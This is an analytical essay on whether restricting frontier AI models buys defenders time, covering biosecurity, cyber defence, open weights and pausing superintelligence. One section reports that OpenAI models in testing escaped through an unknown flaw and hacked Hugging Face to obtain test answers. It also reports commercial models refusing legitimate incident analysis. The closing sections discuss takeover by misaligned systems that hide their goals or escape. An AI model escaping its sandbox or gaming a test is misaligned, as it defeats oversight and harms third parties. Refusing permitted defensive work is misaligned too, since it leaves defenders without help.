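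*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes efforts by the UK, the EU and New Zealand to develop their own rules, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep access to the American market. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set a goal that more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers by 2030. Because that could still leave almost a fifth that don't, they also want to keep attackers from finding out which suppliers might let an order through. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*, a bill before Congress, describes screening as a "stopgap" while the government develops broader oversight.

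### Vaccines in 100 days

The 100 Days Mission, launched in 2021, aims to have tests, treatments and vaccines approved and ready for mass production within 100 days of someone identifying a pandemic threat. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026) concluded in January that the target was "not yet achievable in many areas". Reduced funding is one reason. The full *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) describes cuts by several major donors, and the United States closed Project NextGen and its centres for discovering antiviral drugs.

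An Ebola outbreak soon tested the goal. The Democratic Republic of the Congo declared the outbreak on 15 May 2026, and its cause was Bundibugyo virus, which had no approved vaccine. *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026) describes the response from within CEPI, which funds vaccines against epidemics. Volunteers received the first experimental doses 80 days after the first reported case, less than half the time it took in the West African epidemic of 2014–16. One manufacturer took 14 days to make enough vaccine substance for the first trials.

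But after 100 days there was still no approved vaccine. On 30 November, 199 days after the Congolese declaration, researchers began testing whether the first vaccine designed for this virus prevents the disease. By 29 November, the country had recorded 6,082 deaths among 12,366 confirmed cases, according to Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026).

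CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026) reports that about 620,000 doses had already been made, so production was not the main obstacle by then. Researchers still needed evidence that the vaccine protects people, and a trial takes time to collect it. That wait limits how much AI can help. Lloyd (2026), in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI*, argues that AI's use in defence deserves at least as much attention as the threat. AI can speed up vaccine design, but design was already one of the fast steps in this outbreak.

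### Surveillance, masks and indoor air

Work on a vaccine can begin only once someone has noticed the outbreak. In West Africa, 138 days passed between the first reports to the World Health Organization and the declaration of an international emergency. In 2026, the gap was 12 days. Still, Lurie and Kelland consider case reporting and contact tracing in the Congo far too weak to support even an effective vaccine. Rich countries have gaps too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls the American system "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain kinds of threat. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) proposes continuous monitoring, so that nobody has to set it up in an emergency.

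Under pressure, a first version of a defence can be built quickly. The United States began a national programme to monitor sewage for the coronavirus in September 2020, six months after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. But extending such a programme to most of a country, let alone the world, takes years.

Masks and clean air require less science, and they can work against an airborne pathogen that nobody has identified yet. A government can stockpile masks within months if it orders them before an emergency, but in 2020 many hospitals struggled to buy them because every country wanted them at once. A portable air filter can make a classroom safer in a day, but owners usually improve a building's ventilation only when they renovate. In 2023, the engineering society ASHRAE published a standard for controlling airborne infection in buildings, though it is voluntary unless a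 government adopts it.

The times below for surveillance, masks and air are rough judgements. Those for screening and vaccines come from the cases above.

| Defence | Time needed | Use against an unknown pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| DNA screening for federally funded US buyers | 11 months from policy to full effect | Limited, since screeners must recognise the danger |
| DNA screening by all US suppliers | Until 2028 at the earliest | Limited, for the same reason |
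| Disease surveillance | About 6 months to start, years for wide coverage | Good if it looks for more than known diseases |
| Stockpile of masks | Months to a year | Good if the pathogen is airborne |
| Cleaner indoor air | A day for a room, years for most buildings | Good if the pathogen is airborne |
| New vaccine | 80 days to a first trial, more than 6 months to approval | None until scientists have identified it |

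### The odds in a one-year window

Commey's formula gives the chance that defenders finish before attackers obtain a substitute or the window ends. Suppose that selected defenders get a model one year before the public, that their protection takes two years on average (m = 0.5) and that attackers get a substitute after six months on average (s = 2). The probability of success is

[0.5/2.5] × [1 − e^(−2.5 × 1)] = 0.20 × 0.92 = 0.18

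Both rates are illustrative. Two years is plausible for a large programme, given how long the American screening policy is taking, and six months assumes that biology resembles hacking. The 18% probability again consists of lucky cases, and keeping the model from the public for ever would raise it only to 20%.

### Why the delay can still be worth having

A biosecurity programme has many parts. Some can be ready long before the whole, and those that are finished late still help. If a stockpile of masks took six months to build on average, so that m = 2, it would have a 49% chance of being ready in time.

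The delay also shortens the time people are exposed. Suppose that wide access to a model creates a 1% chance per year of an attack that kills a million people, and that good defences will be ready in two years. Without a delay, the chance of an attack before the defences are ready is about 2%. A six-month delay reduces it to about 1.5%, which saves 5,000 lives on average even if defenders finish no sooner. This assumes that defenders start work before the model has spread.

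Several short delays can add up. In the example, a second six-month delay would reduce the chance of an attack to about 1%. But a delay in getting materials, such as from DNA screening, adds nothing to the total if attackers can get them while they wait for the model.

Starting earlier helps even more. Suppose a forecast lets defenders begin a year before the model exists. They have a 39% chance of finishing within that year (1 − e^(−0.5)), and if they don't, they still have the 18% chance from before. Their total chance of finishing in time is about 50% (0.39 + 0.61 × 0.18).

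| Change | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| None | 18% |
| Window of two years instead of one | 20% |
| Attackers need a year on average | 26% |
| Defenders need a year on average | 32% |
| Defenders start a year earlier | 50% |

If a defence takes two years to build and the delay lasts six months, defenders would need a head start of more than 18 months. They may have one against the more serious threat, a new weapon. If Anthropic is right that its September model could not replace the experts needed to make one, defenders can start preparing for a model that could. Vaccines against known diseases may do little against a new one, which is a reason to put masks, clean air and broad surveillance first.

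### The case for restricting access as long as possible

Others would draw a different lesson from these numbers. If defence against biological attacks will remain slower than attack for decades, ending a restriction is dangerous whenever it happens, and each additional year of restriction is valuable. If the chance of attack would otherwise be 1% per year and no adequate defence is expected, a ten-year restriction would avoid a risk of nearly 10%.

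A narrow restriction may also hinder legitimate users less in biology than in hacking, since few biology users need the riskiest help. SecureBio would restrict only a small set of the riskiest topics, open other risky ones to verified researchers and leave the rest to everyone. Anthropic moved in this direction in August 2026. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Fable 5 now blocks about 85% fewer biology requests but still bars risky work in virology and toxicology. The remaining restrictions affect some vaccine developers, who need a quick way to get verified.

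This is a good argument for keeping such safeguards on closed models permanently. It is much harder to apply to all models, because every developer in every country that could train a dangerous model would have to keep its weights private or leave the ability out, and the number of such developers grows as training gets cheaper. Filtering the training data would help, but only if all open-weight developers did it and the gap in the models' knowledge lasted. Chip controls would not be enough on their own either. Toner considers them useless against someone with eight chips in a basement, and enforcing a permanent ban would eventually mean monitoring private computers. She notes that some people concerned with AI safety have argued for totalitarian surveillance as a long-term answer to dangerous technology.

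An agreement may also come too late for the lower threshold. If open-weight models have already reached the level of Claude Opus 4 in biology, no agreement can recall them. An agreement on models that could help develop new weapons could still come in time, and the case for a long restriction is strongest for those models.

Controls on materials should last longer than controls on models, because publishing a model's weights does not give anyone DNA or laboratory equipment. But controls on materials can still weaken as the technology spreads. Laboratories that make DNA on their own machines bypass commercial suppliers, so the new American policy requires these machines to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised. Gronvall points out that this requirement applies only to new machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange machines already in use, but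 doesn't require it.

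## Does restricting access slow attackers more than defenders?

Restricting access to a model delays anyone who can't get an equally good one another way. That includes many hospitals, small firms and volunteer programmers, but also most attackers with little skill or money. Intelligence agencies and organised criminals are delayed less, because they can steal, copy or buy a substitute. Whether a restriction does more good than harm depends largely on how much damage unskilled attackers would do with the model, and on how quickly the excluded defenders would have used it to improve their defences.

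### The case against restriction

Saxe (2026), a security practitioner, argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that skilled attackers hardly need the models that companies withhold, because they can already break into almost any organisation by traditional methods. They also have good reason to avoid closed models, since the developer's staff watch for abuse. Instead, they can take an open-weight model that is a few months behind, remove its safety training and train it further for hacking. Saxe expects defenders to gain more than attackers from wide access because defenders are more numerous, have far more computing power and control the software under attack.

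Saxe still supports monitoring on closed models but thinks American companies should also publish stronger open-weight models, even though attackers would use them too. Otherwise much of the democratic world may end up running Chinese models on its servers, which Saxe considers the greater danger.

Other critics argue that waiting for access harms defenders. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, argues that banks, hospitals and utilities stay vulnerable while they lack the best tools, and that attackers carry on regardless. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, looks at countries that can't train their own models. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer AI chips. For many of the others, open-weight models are one of the few ways to build AI systems they control. Gomes expects restrictions to push their users towards informal channels and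 foreign providers that nobody supervises.

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point to the history of fuzzers, programs that feed software unusual inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have for years found flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download them, but they became mainly a tool of defence, partly because defenders know their own systems better than attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan think restricting AI models can gain a few months at most and cuts off many legitimate users. They would rather spend the effort on helping schools, hospitals and power grids withstand attacks.

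They acknowledge, however, that a restriction may help in the short run, and the history they describe supports this. When the internet was new, attackers had the advantage, and 15-year-olds could take down major shopping sites and search engines. Defenders eventually caught up, but a few months' delay would have been useful before then.

### Three groups, three delays

Commey's analysis separates three groups, which makes it possible to compare who loses most from restricted access. Sophisticated attackers include state agencies and organised criminals. Opportunistic attackers act mainly because a tool is cheap and easy to use. The third group is the many dispersed defenders, such as hospitals and volunteer maintainers.

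Commey first adds up how long each group has the capability, counting later years for less. If the discount rate is r, having it for ever from today is worth 1/r years. A group that gets a substitute after T years has e^(−rT)/r. Averaged over all possible waiting times at a substitution rate of s, this comes to

s / [r(s + r)]

Subtracting this from 1/r gives the time that the restriction takes away from the group:

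1/r − s / [r(s + r)] = 1/(s + r)

A group that finds substitutes faster loses less discounted time with the capability. A restriction therefore leaves sophisticated attackers with more of that time than defenders if and only if the attackers find substitutes faster.

The effect of publishing the weights follows from the same rates. By time t, a group has found a substitute with probability 1 − e^(−st). Publication raises that to 1, so it adds e^(−st). If the model increases what the group can do by an amount q, publication adds

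q × e^(−st)

of expected capability. The table uses Commey's illustrative baseline, with a discount rate of 35% a year. It sets q to 1 for every group and assumes that opportunistic attackers never find a substitute.

| Group | Substitution rate | Average wait | Discounted time lost to restriction | Capability that release adds after one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 0.77 years | 0.39 |
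| Dispersed defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 0.95 years | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic attackers | 0 | No substitute | 2.86 years | 1.00 |

In this example, the objection is right about sophisticated attackers. The restriction delays them less than it delays defenders, which gives them an advantage of 0.18 discounted years, or about two months. But it delays opportunistic attackers three times as much as defenders. Most of what the restriction prevents is misuse by these attackers, which an assessment limited to spies and organised gangs would miss.

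Setting the rate for opportunistic attackers to zero is too favourable to restriction, though. They can't steal a model, but they can download the next open-weight one. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of open-weight models with their safeguards deliberately removed. If an adequate open-weight model appears after six months on average, the opportunists' rate is 2 and they lose about five months of discounted time. Many small defenders are waiting for the same release, so restriction then delays weak attackers and weak defenders about equally. Whether that helps depends on what each group would have done with the model in those months.

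### When release helps attackers more

Commey gives two cases that contradict the idea that release always favours the excluded defender. In one, defenders find substitutes quickly and attackers don't. The attackers' rate is 0.2, so they wait five years on average, and the defenders' rate is 1.5, so they wait eight months. The model is equally useful to both. After one year, release adds

- e^(−0.2) = 0.82 for attackers
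- e^(−1.5) = 0.22 for defenders

Publishing the weights therefore adds about 3.7 times as much capability to attackers as to defenders, because most defenders would have had the capability by then anyway. This case could describe an isolated terrorist group facing defenders who can apply for vetted access. A programme that admits more defenders speeds up their access without speeding up the attackers', so publishing the weights becomes less useful for defence.

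In the other case, attackers find substitutes much faster, at a rate of 2 compared with 0.5 for defenders. If the model were equally useful to both, release would add 0.14 for attackers and 0.61 for defenders after one year. If the model were five times as useful for attack as for defence, release would add 5 × e^(−2) = 0.68 for attackers, slightly more than the defenders' 0.61. With these rates, the model has to be about 4.5 times as useful to attackers for release to help them more than defenders after one year. After two years it would have to be 20 times as useful, because nearly all the attackers would have a substitute by then.

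If a state already has an equally good model, withholding another one does not slow that state and may deprive defenders of a tool they could use against it. The only remaining reasons to restrict access are to slow other attackers and to avoid losses that could not be reversed after publication.

### Comparing four policies

A small gain in capability for attackers can do more harm than a large gain for defenders prevents, so knowing who gains more doesn't settle which policy is best. Commey therefore also simulates the overall result of four policies. Controlled access keeps the model on the developer's service or restricts access in some other way. A defender-first window gives defenders access before the weights are published. The other two policies publish the weights immediately, one with safeguards that a skilled user can remove and the other with minimal restrictions. Each policy's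 score is the benefits to users minus the harm from attacks, the losses from waiting and a one-time loss for anything irreversible.

Commey scored the policies under 2,048 combinations of values for 13 inputs, spread evenly over chosen ranges, then repeated this with narrower and wider ranges.

| Policy | Score at the baseline (higher is better) | Best policy, main ranges | Best policy, wide ranges |
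|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.11 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | −1.07 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | −1.46 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights, minimal restrictions | −1.96 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

These percentages are shares of settings. They would be probabilities only if every setting were equally likely to describe the real world, which nobody has measured. Changing only the ranges also changes the shares, with controlled access best in 7.7% of settings with narrow ranges, 18.3% with the main ones and 32.3% with wide ones. Someone who chose different ranges could get another ranking without making an error.

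The simulation is more useful for showing which disagreements matter. Controlled access is best in 2.5% of settings when opportunistic misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it is in the highest. As the extra everyday benefits of release grow from the lowest quarter of their range to the highest, the share of settings where controlled access is best falls from 31.5% to 6.5%. The speed of sophisticated attackers, which Saxe's argument depends on, matters less. The share falls from 25.3% where they are slowest to 12.9% where they are fastest.

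Open weights with safeguards are the best policy in 26.8% of settings where each additional defender contributes the least, and in 60.4% where each contributes the most. Commey also assumes in every setting that open release reaches more than five times as much of the defensive community as controlled access does. That may be true of who can get the model, but Anthropic's open-source reports show that finding more flaws helps little when volunteers have no time to fix them.

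### Access and protection

The simulation's main version assumes that everyone can use published weights immediately. Commey also tested delays of up to nine months before attackers and defenders could use them effectively. With these delays and otherwise baseline settings, immediate release with safeguards beats a defender-first window only if defenders become effective sooner than sophisticated attackers.

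Supporters of restriction doubt that defenders would put new AI tools to use as quickly as attackers. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI says a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week but a hospital can't adapt that fast, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The hospital has to test a new tool, train people to supervise it and avoid interrupting treatment.

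In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) call hospitals, utilities and port authorities "trailing-edge organizations". They run important systems but have too few security staff and a lot of old software. Security companies have little incentive to build products for such small and varied customers. A US government programme is therefore spending more than $40 million on tools that find and repair flaws in hospital systems, and one team will test its tools on a simulated hospital.

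Most hospitals could do little with a file of weights, which weakens the claim that restriction mainly hurts them. The defenders who lose most are probably those who have the skill to use a model but lack the connections to get early access, such as independent researchers, smaller security companies and competent volunteer maintainers. Hospitals would benefit later from the products and fixes those people make.

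A hospital that can't use a published model can't use a restricted one either, which weakens the case for restriction. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to use the time gained by restricting access to choose the defenders who most urgently need help, pay for tools that suit them and send engineers to install those tools.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Supporters of open models often cite the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, whose staff turned to GLM-5.2 after commercial models refused to analyse the attack. The intruder had uploaded a malicious dataset, used it to run code on one of the company's servers, collected credentials, and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. The company's monitoring, which uses language models to sort warnings, detected the break-in.

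Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the commercial models' safeguards couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to complete an analysis in hours instead of the usual days, and none of the stolen credentials in the records left the company.

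Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) revealed that its own models were the intruder. The company had been testing how well they could hack, with some of their safeguards turned off. The models used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face in search of the test's answers. Safeguards were weak on the attacking side and strict on the defending side, a combination the research firm Forrester called a "governance faceplant".

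The break-in does show that filters on a closed model can stop legitimate defenders when they most need help. It also shows that a capable model on a company's own machines can serve as a backup and keep secrets in-house. Hugging Face recommends having one ready before an attack.

The Hugging Face case is much weaker evidence about whether developers should delay new models. The Anthropic models that refused were already on public sale, and their filters caused the problem. GLM-5.2 had been public for about a month and was roughly four months behind the best closed models in hacking, but it was good enough to analyse the records. A rule that delayed only the most capable weights by a few months would probably have left Hugging Face with an adequate tool, but a ban on all capable open-weight models would not have.

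There were also possible alternatives to publication. Commey suggests that developers could give identified responders an emergency mode that is limited to one case and records every action. Another option is for an organisation to run a vetted, unpublished model itself. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme within days, though that was too late for the first analysis. Most small organisations would also have had trouble copying Hugging Face's solution, because few have the machines or skilled staff to run a large model.

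Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". No one ran the same analysis with other models to measure how much GLM-5.2 contributed.

The permissiveness that made GLM-5.2 useful to Hugging Face is just as useful to attackers. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks that SaferAI gave it, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking test. CAISI's assessment, published by NIST, also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop exploits.

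### Who gets early access

A programme that gives defenders access first has to choose which defenders to include, and the first choices for Mythos Preview left obvious gaps. Nextgov's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026) describes complaints from companies that supply systems for controlling physical equipment. Hackers often target these systems, but the programme had started mainly with large technology and finance companies. According to GARP, an association of risk managers, a vice chair of the US Federal Reserve reported that banks of all sizes had also expressed concern about access. The American Action Forum cites critics who said that a handful of mostly American companies were getting protection while systems elsewhere stayed exposed.

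Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* adds that 50 companies can't replace the knowledge of the whole research community. Someone who understands medical devices, industrial controls or a less common programming language may find flaws that a large software company would overlook. The essay proposes giving these specialists access under agreed conditions, which would fill some of the gaps without giving the model to everyone.

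Both leading developers have since given more defenders access. Anthropic widened access in June and again in October. In September, OpenAI promised essential services $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical support (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*). Later that month, it offered Ukraine's government access to help protect civilian infrastructure. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, published in November, reports that NATO had used up to 300 billion tokens a month.

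These programmes show that a developer can give many more defenders access without publishing the weights, which answers part of the objection. But promises of money and tokens don't mean that systems have been repaired, and the developers still decide who qualifies.

The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* notes that volunteer maintainers could rarely afford the best security tools, although much of the world's infrastructure depends on their software. Anthropic and OpenAI now offer some of them free use of ordinary AI coding tools. According to daily.dev, Anthropic's offer covers up to 10,000 maintainers for six months and is worth about $1,200 each. A project can qualify with, for example, 5,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub or a million monthly downloads. A little-known program inside a medical device may have neither, and its maintainer will still need help after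 six months.

### Who profits from restriction and release

Developers can also profit from restricting access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic and OpenAI can influence which security companies succeed by choosing which ones get the strongest models, and they can charge for access while they consider going public. Some analysts quoted by Fortune (2026) dismissed the limited releases as mostly marketing.

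Commey explains why such a company might restrict access too much. The company keeps the subscription income, the usage data and the customers who depend on it, but doesn't bear most of the losses of defenders who are denied access. It gets these benefits even if the restriction gives defenders no head start.

Publishing a model can also be profitable, because it can undercut a competitor's paid product, attract developers or establish a technical standard, while the victims of misuse suffer most of the harm. Commey gives the example of Meta, which acknowledged that it would benefit if many people built on its Llama models. Profit may therefore lead some companies to publish too much, just as it may lead others to restrict too much.

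The best-known people in the dispute have commercial interests in it. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, contrasts Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who wants more American open models, with the more cautious Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued after the break-in that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". His company's business is built on open-source AI (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*).

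Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who founded DeepLearning.AI, goes further in the letter *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, accusing closed-model companies of stoking fear so that regulation will hold back their open-weight competitors. Those companies and Delangue may both have a commercial interest in what they claim, but that doesn't make them wrong about the danger or him wrong about the refusals.

Outsiders could judge these claims better if developers published more about how their restrictions work. Commey proposes that developers record how often they block legitimate defensive work, how long it takes to get an exception, and how long defenders with access take to deploy a tested fix. Without these records, nobody can tell whether a restriction gives defenders a head start or only gives some customers a better product.

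## Does buying time help when the danger is the AI system itself?

Extra time can also reduce the danger from AI systems that escape human control, but only if it comes from slowing both the development of those systems and their use inside the companies that build them. Delaying public release hinders misuse but does little to reduce this danger, and may increase it. A slowdown of a few years looks worthwhile under fairly modest assumptions about safety research. No company could gain that much time alone, because the leaders are only months ahead of their rivals.

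### Why Toner leaves this danger out

Toner's argument for adaptation excludes what she calls "loss of control," in which AI systems pursue goals their developers never intended and people can no longer stop them. Societies have often faced new tools that gave criminals more power, and they have usually adapted over time. But they have no experience with machines more capable than humans, so she is much less hopeful that adaptation would work in this case.

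There may also be no adaptation buffer, because an AI system could escape control before its developer releases it. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that one of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was an internal research prototype. People outside OpenAI therefore had no time to prepare for it.

Buying time therefore requires slowing the development of the most advanced AI systems. Researchers would use that time mainly for *alignment*, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. They want to finish enough of this work before anyone builds a *superintelligence*, an AI system far more capable than people at nearly everything.

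### State risk and step risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of risk. A *state risk* grows with the time people spend in some condition. Without a way to deflect asteroids, for example, the chance that one has hit the Earth rises every year. A *step risk* comes from a transition, and people face it once, however long they wait beforehand. Building the first superintelligence is mainly a step risk.

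Misuse such as extortion is closer to a state risk, where total harm depends on how long the exposure lasts, so a delay prevents some of it even if nobody uses the time to prepare. Delaying a dangerous step only postpones the danger unless the step becomes safer in the meantime.

Waiting also leaves civilisation exposed to other risks. Suppose there is a 0.2% chance each year of a catastrophe such as nuclear war, and a safe superintelligence would end that risk. Building it today carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, so the chance of survival is 90%. If a year's pause reduces the risk from building it to 9.5%, the chance of survival rises to 0.998 × 0.905, or 90.3%. If the pause reduces that risk only to 9.9%, the chance of survival falls to 0.998 × 0.901, or 89.9%. Each year of pausing therefore has to cut the risk from building superintelligence by about 0.2 percentage points to improve the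 chance of survival.

Now suppose safety research removes a tenth of the remaining transition risk each year. The first year lowers the risk from 10% to 9%, which is five times the reduction needed to justify the pause. Later reductions are smaller, and waiting stops being worthwhile after about 16 years, when the risk is a little under 2%. But if researchers could make no progress without a more advanced system to study, even one year of waiting would be wasted.

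### Why the last year may be worth the most

In a 2022 essay, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez urged more alignment researchers to work on "buying time". They estimated that about 20% were doing so and recommended 40–60%. Their examples included tests that reveal dangerous behaviour, experiments that make the risks more concrete, and meetings to build trust between AI companies. A researcher who delays dangerous AI by a year gives everyone in the field another year to work, including the few people whose work matters most.

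They expected a year just before dangerous AI arrives to be the most valuable. By then there would be more alignment researchers, and those researchers would know what kind of system they had to make safe. They could also use AI assistants, which might make a year of research 5 to 10 times as valuable as it was in 2022. Some research has to happen in sequence, so hiring more people can't fully replace time.

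This would explain why a pause could be useful now even if it would have achieved little in the days of GPT-2. The AI blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes someone who, for that reason, used to think slowing down was pointless, but changed their mind after seeing how much AI agents had sped up the best alignment researchers they knew. But agents also speed up the development of more capable models. Larsen and colleagues' estimate assumes that people can direct the assistants mainly towards safety.

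Many people who worried about AI had dismissed slowing it down as hopeless. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) objected that they applied a double standard, because they took the enormous difficulty of alignment as a reason to try harder but the difficulty of slowing AI as a reason not to try. She also thought they treated any temporary delay as worthless.

Grace lists valuable technologies that people have held back out of caution, including nuclear energy, human cloning and some early experiments with recombinant DNA. Hardly any country pursues human cloning, even though no global authority forces countries to stop. These cases show that restraint is possible, but not that it is always wise. One of her examples, a US ban on human trials of strep A vaccines, lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year. Most of her examples also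 offered less military and commercial advantage than governments expect from AI.

### Spending a lead on safety

A company that is well ahead of its rivals can, without anyone else's agreement, stop making its models more capable and work on safety until a rival has almost caught up. People call this *burning a lead*. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers it relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself. However, he estimates that the current leader is only a few months ahead.

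Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, discusses the same strategy in a 2026 essay on what he calls capability restraint. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If the leader stopped, a rival with a tenth of its computing power would need 3.3 halvings, or about 27 months, to catch up, and a rival with a hundredth would need about 53 months. The leader's closest competitors have far more computing power than that, so they would catch up much sooner.

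Keeping the model private rules out distillation, but theft can still shorten the lead. If thieves steal the weights at a constant rate of s a year, a lead of L years gives the developer an average of

(1 − e^(−sL)) / s

years before it either runs out or ends in theft. With a two-year lead and an illustrative theft rate of 0.2 a year, the developer gets about 20 months. At a rate of 2 a year, it gets only six.

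The company also has to use its lead for safety work. If it uses the months to build an even more capable model, the lead protects only its market position. And if only the careful companies slow down, a careless one may overtake them. Larsen considered this the strongest argument against buying time.

### What waiting costs people alive today

About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. Bostrom therefore compares building it to a risky operation on a patient who will die without it. His paper counts only the interests of people alive now.

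In the simplest version, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years if it goes well. The second figure is the life expectancy of someone who keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old forever. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it immediately raises average life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. If a successful launch gave people only 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 33%.

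People can also wait for a safer launch. Bostrom's next model has a yearly death rate of m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The chance that a launch today would kill everyone is p₀, and safety research reduces it at a continuous rate r. The best time to wait is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

At that moment, the safety gained by waiting slightly longer equals the loss from people who would die in the meantime. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately. The table applies the formula to several starting risks and speeds of safety research.

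| Risk if launched today | 1% of remaining risk removed per year | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

If the starting risk is 50%, the best wait is longest when safety research is fairly slow. With very slow research, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths in the meantime, while a short wait is enough to get most of the benefit if research is very fast. Very long waits are best only when the starting risk is very high and research is slow.

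In Bostrom's refinements, the best wait before launch gets longer if people value distant years less, or if each extra year matters less to someone who already expects a long life. It usually gets shorter if life after launch is better as well as longer, or if the old, sick and poor get extra weight, since they have less to lose and may not live to see a later launch.

The timing of the pause matters more. Once a system is ready but not yet in wide use, researchers can study the system itself and use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects very rapid safety progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for perhaps another year, and then a slowdown. In this version of the model, the best choice is often to pause for a few months to a few years at that stage. In some cases it is also best to move faster beforehand to reach that stage sooner.

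Bostrom also models safety tests during the pause. The best plan then has no fixed end date. Developers launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. Bostrom therefore opposes long pauses in most cases, and early pauses that use up time before there is much to study, but not all pauses.

### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's death rate is too high. Bostrom's model assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, while the actual figure is about 0.75%, or 60 million of the world's 8 billion people. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day gives roughly the same rate. Bostrom chose 2.5% to match an average of 40 remaining years of life, but the risk of death varies with age, so the actual death rate is the better guide for the next few years.

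Carlsmith also calls it "a morally glaring omission" to ignore future people when the whole future of humanity is at stake. If their existence counts, the main risk of waiting is that some other catastrophe destroys civilisation first, and he puts the chance of that at about 0.1% a year.

In the earlier example, with a 10% starting risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait depends heavily on these choices. The formula gives no wait at all with Bostrom's death rate and almost five years with Carlsmith's. If only the survival of civilisation counts, the best wait is about 16 years, even with a background risk of 0.2%, twice Carlsmith's estimate.

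Carlsmith concludes that a pause is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. He expects safety research to reduce the risk that fast for several years, though perhaps not for decades. His numbers for deaths over the next few years are better, but both models depend on how fast safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. He also criticises people who would pause until there is a formal proof of safety, because other risks would continue in the meantime.

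### Delaying only the public release

A company can withhold a model from the public while its own staff use it to build the next one. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 post on the blog AI Futures Notes, argues that delaying public release in this way may increase the risk of an AI takeover. The decisive moment would be when a company hands its AI research to a system with the wrong goals, because that system could pass those goals on to its successors. By the time the company considered releasing a successor powerful enough to take over, it would probably be too late, since that successor might be able to hide its intentions, influence the decision or escape.

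Delaying release also leaves outsiders with an outdated idea of what AI can do. Politicians, independent researchers and the public see only weaker models, so they have less reason to act and worse tools for safety research. The few people with access to the strongest model gain power over everyone else. The post gives Mythos Preview as an example. Anthropic's staff had been using a version of it since February 2026 while the public waited. The post recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use.

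This conflicts with the case for defender-first windows, which are meant to create a gap in access between selected users and the public. The post says that delays probably reduce misuse in the short run, but that the danger from models like Mythos Preview is too small to justify them. This may underrate the benefit, given how many flaws Mozilla fixed with its early access, though those fixes did not slow Anthropic's own AI research.

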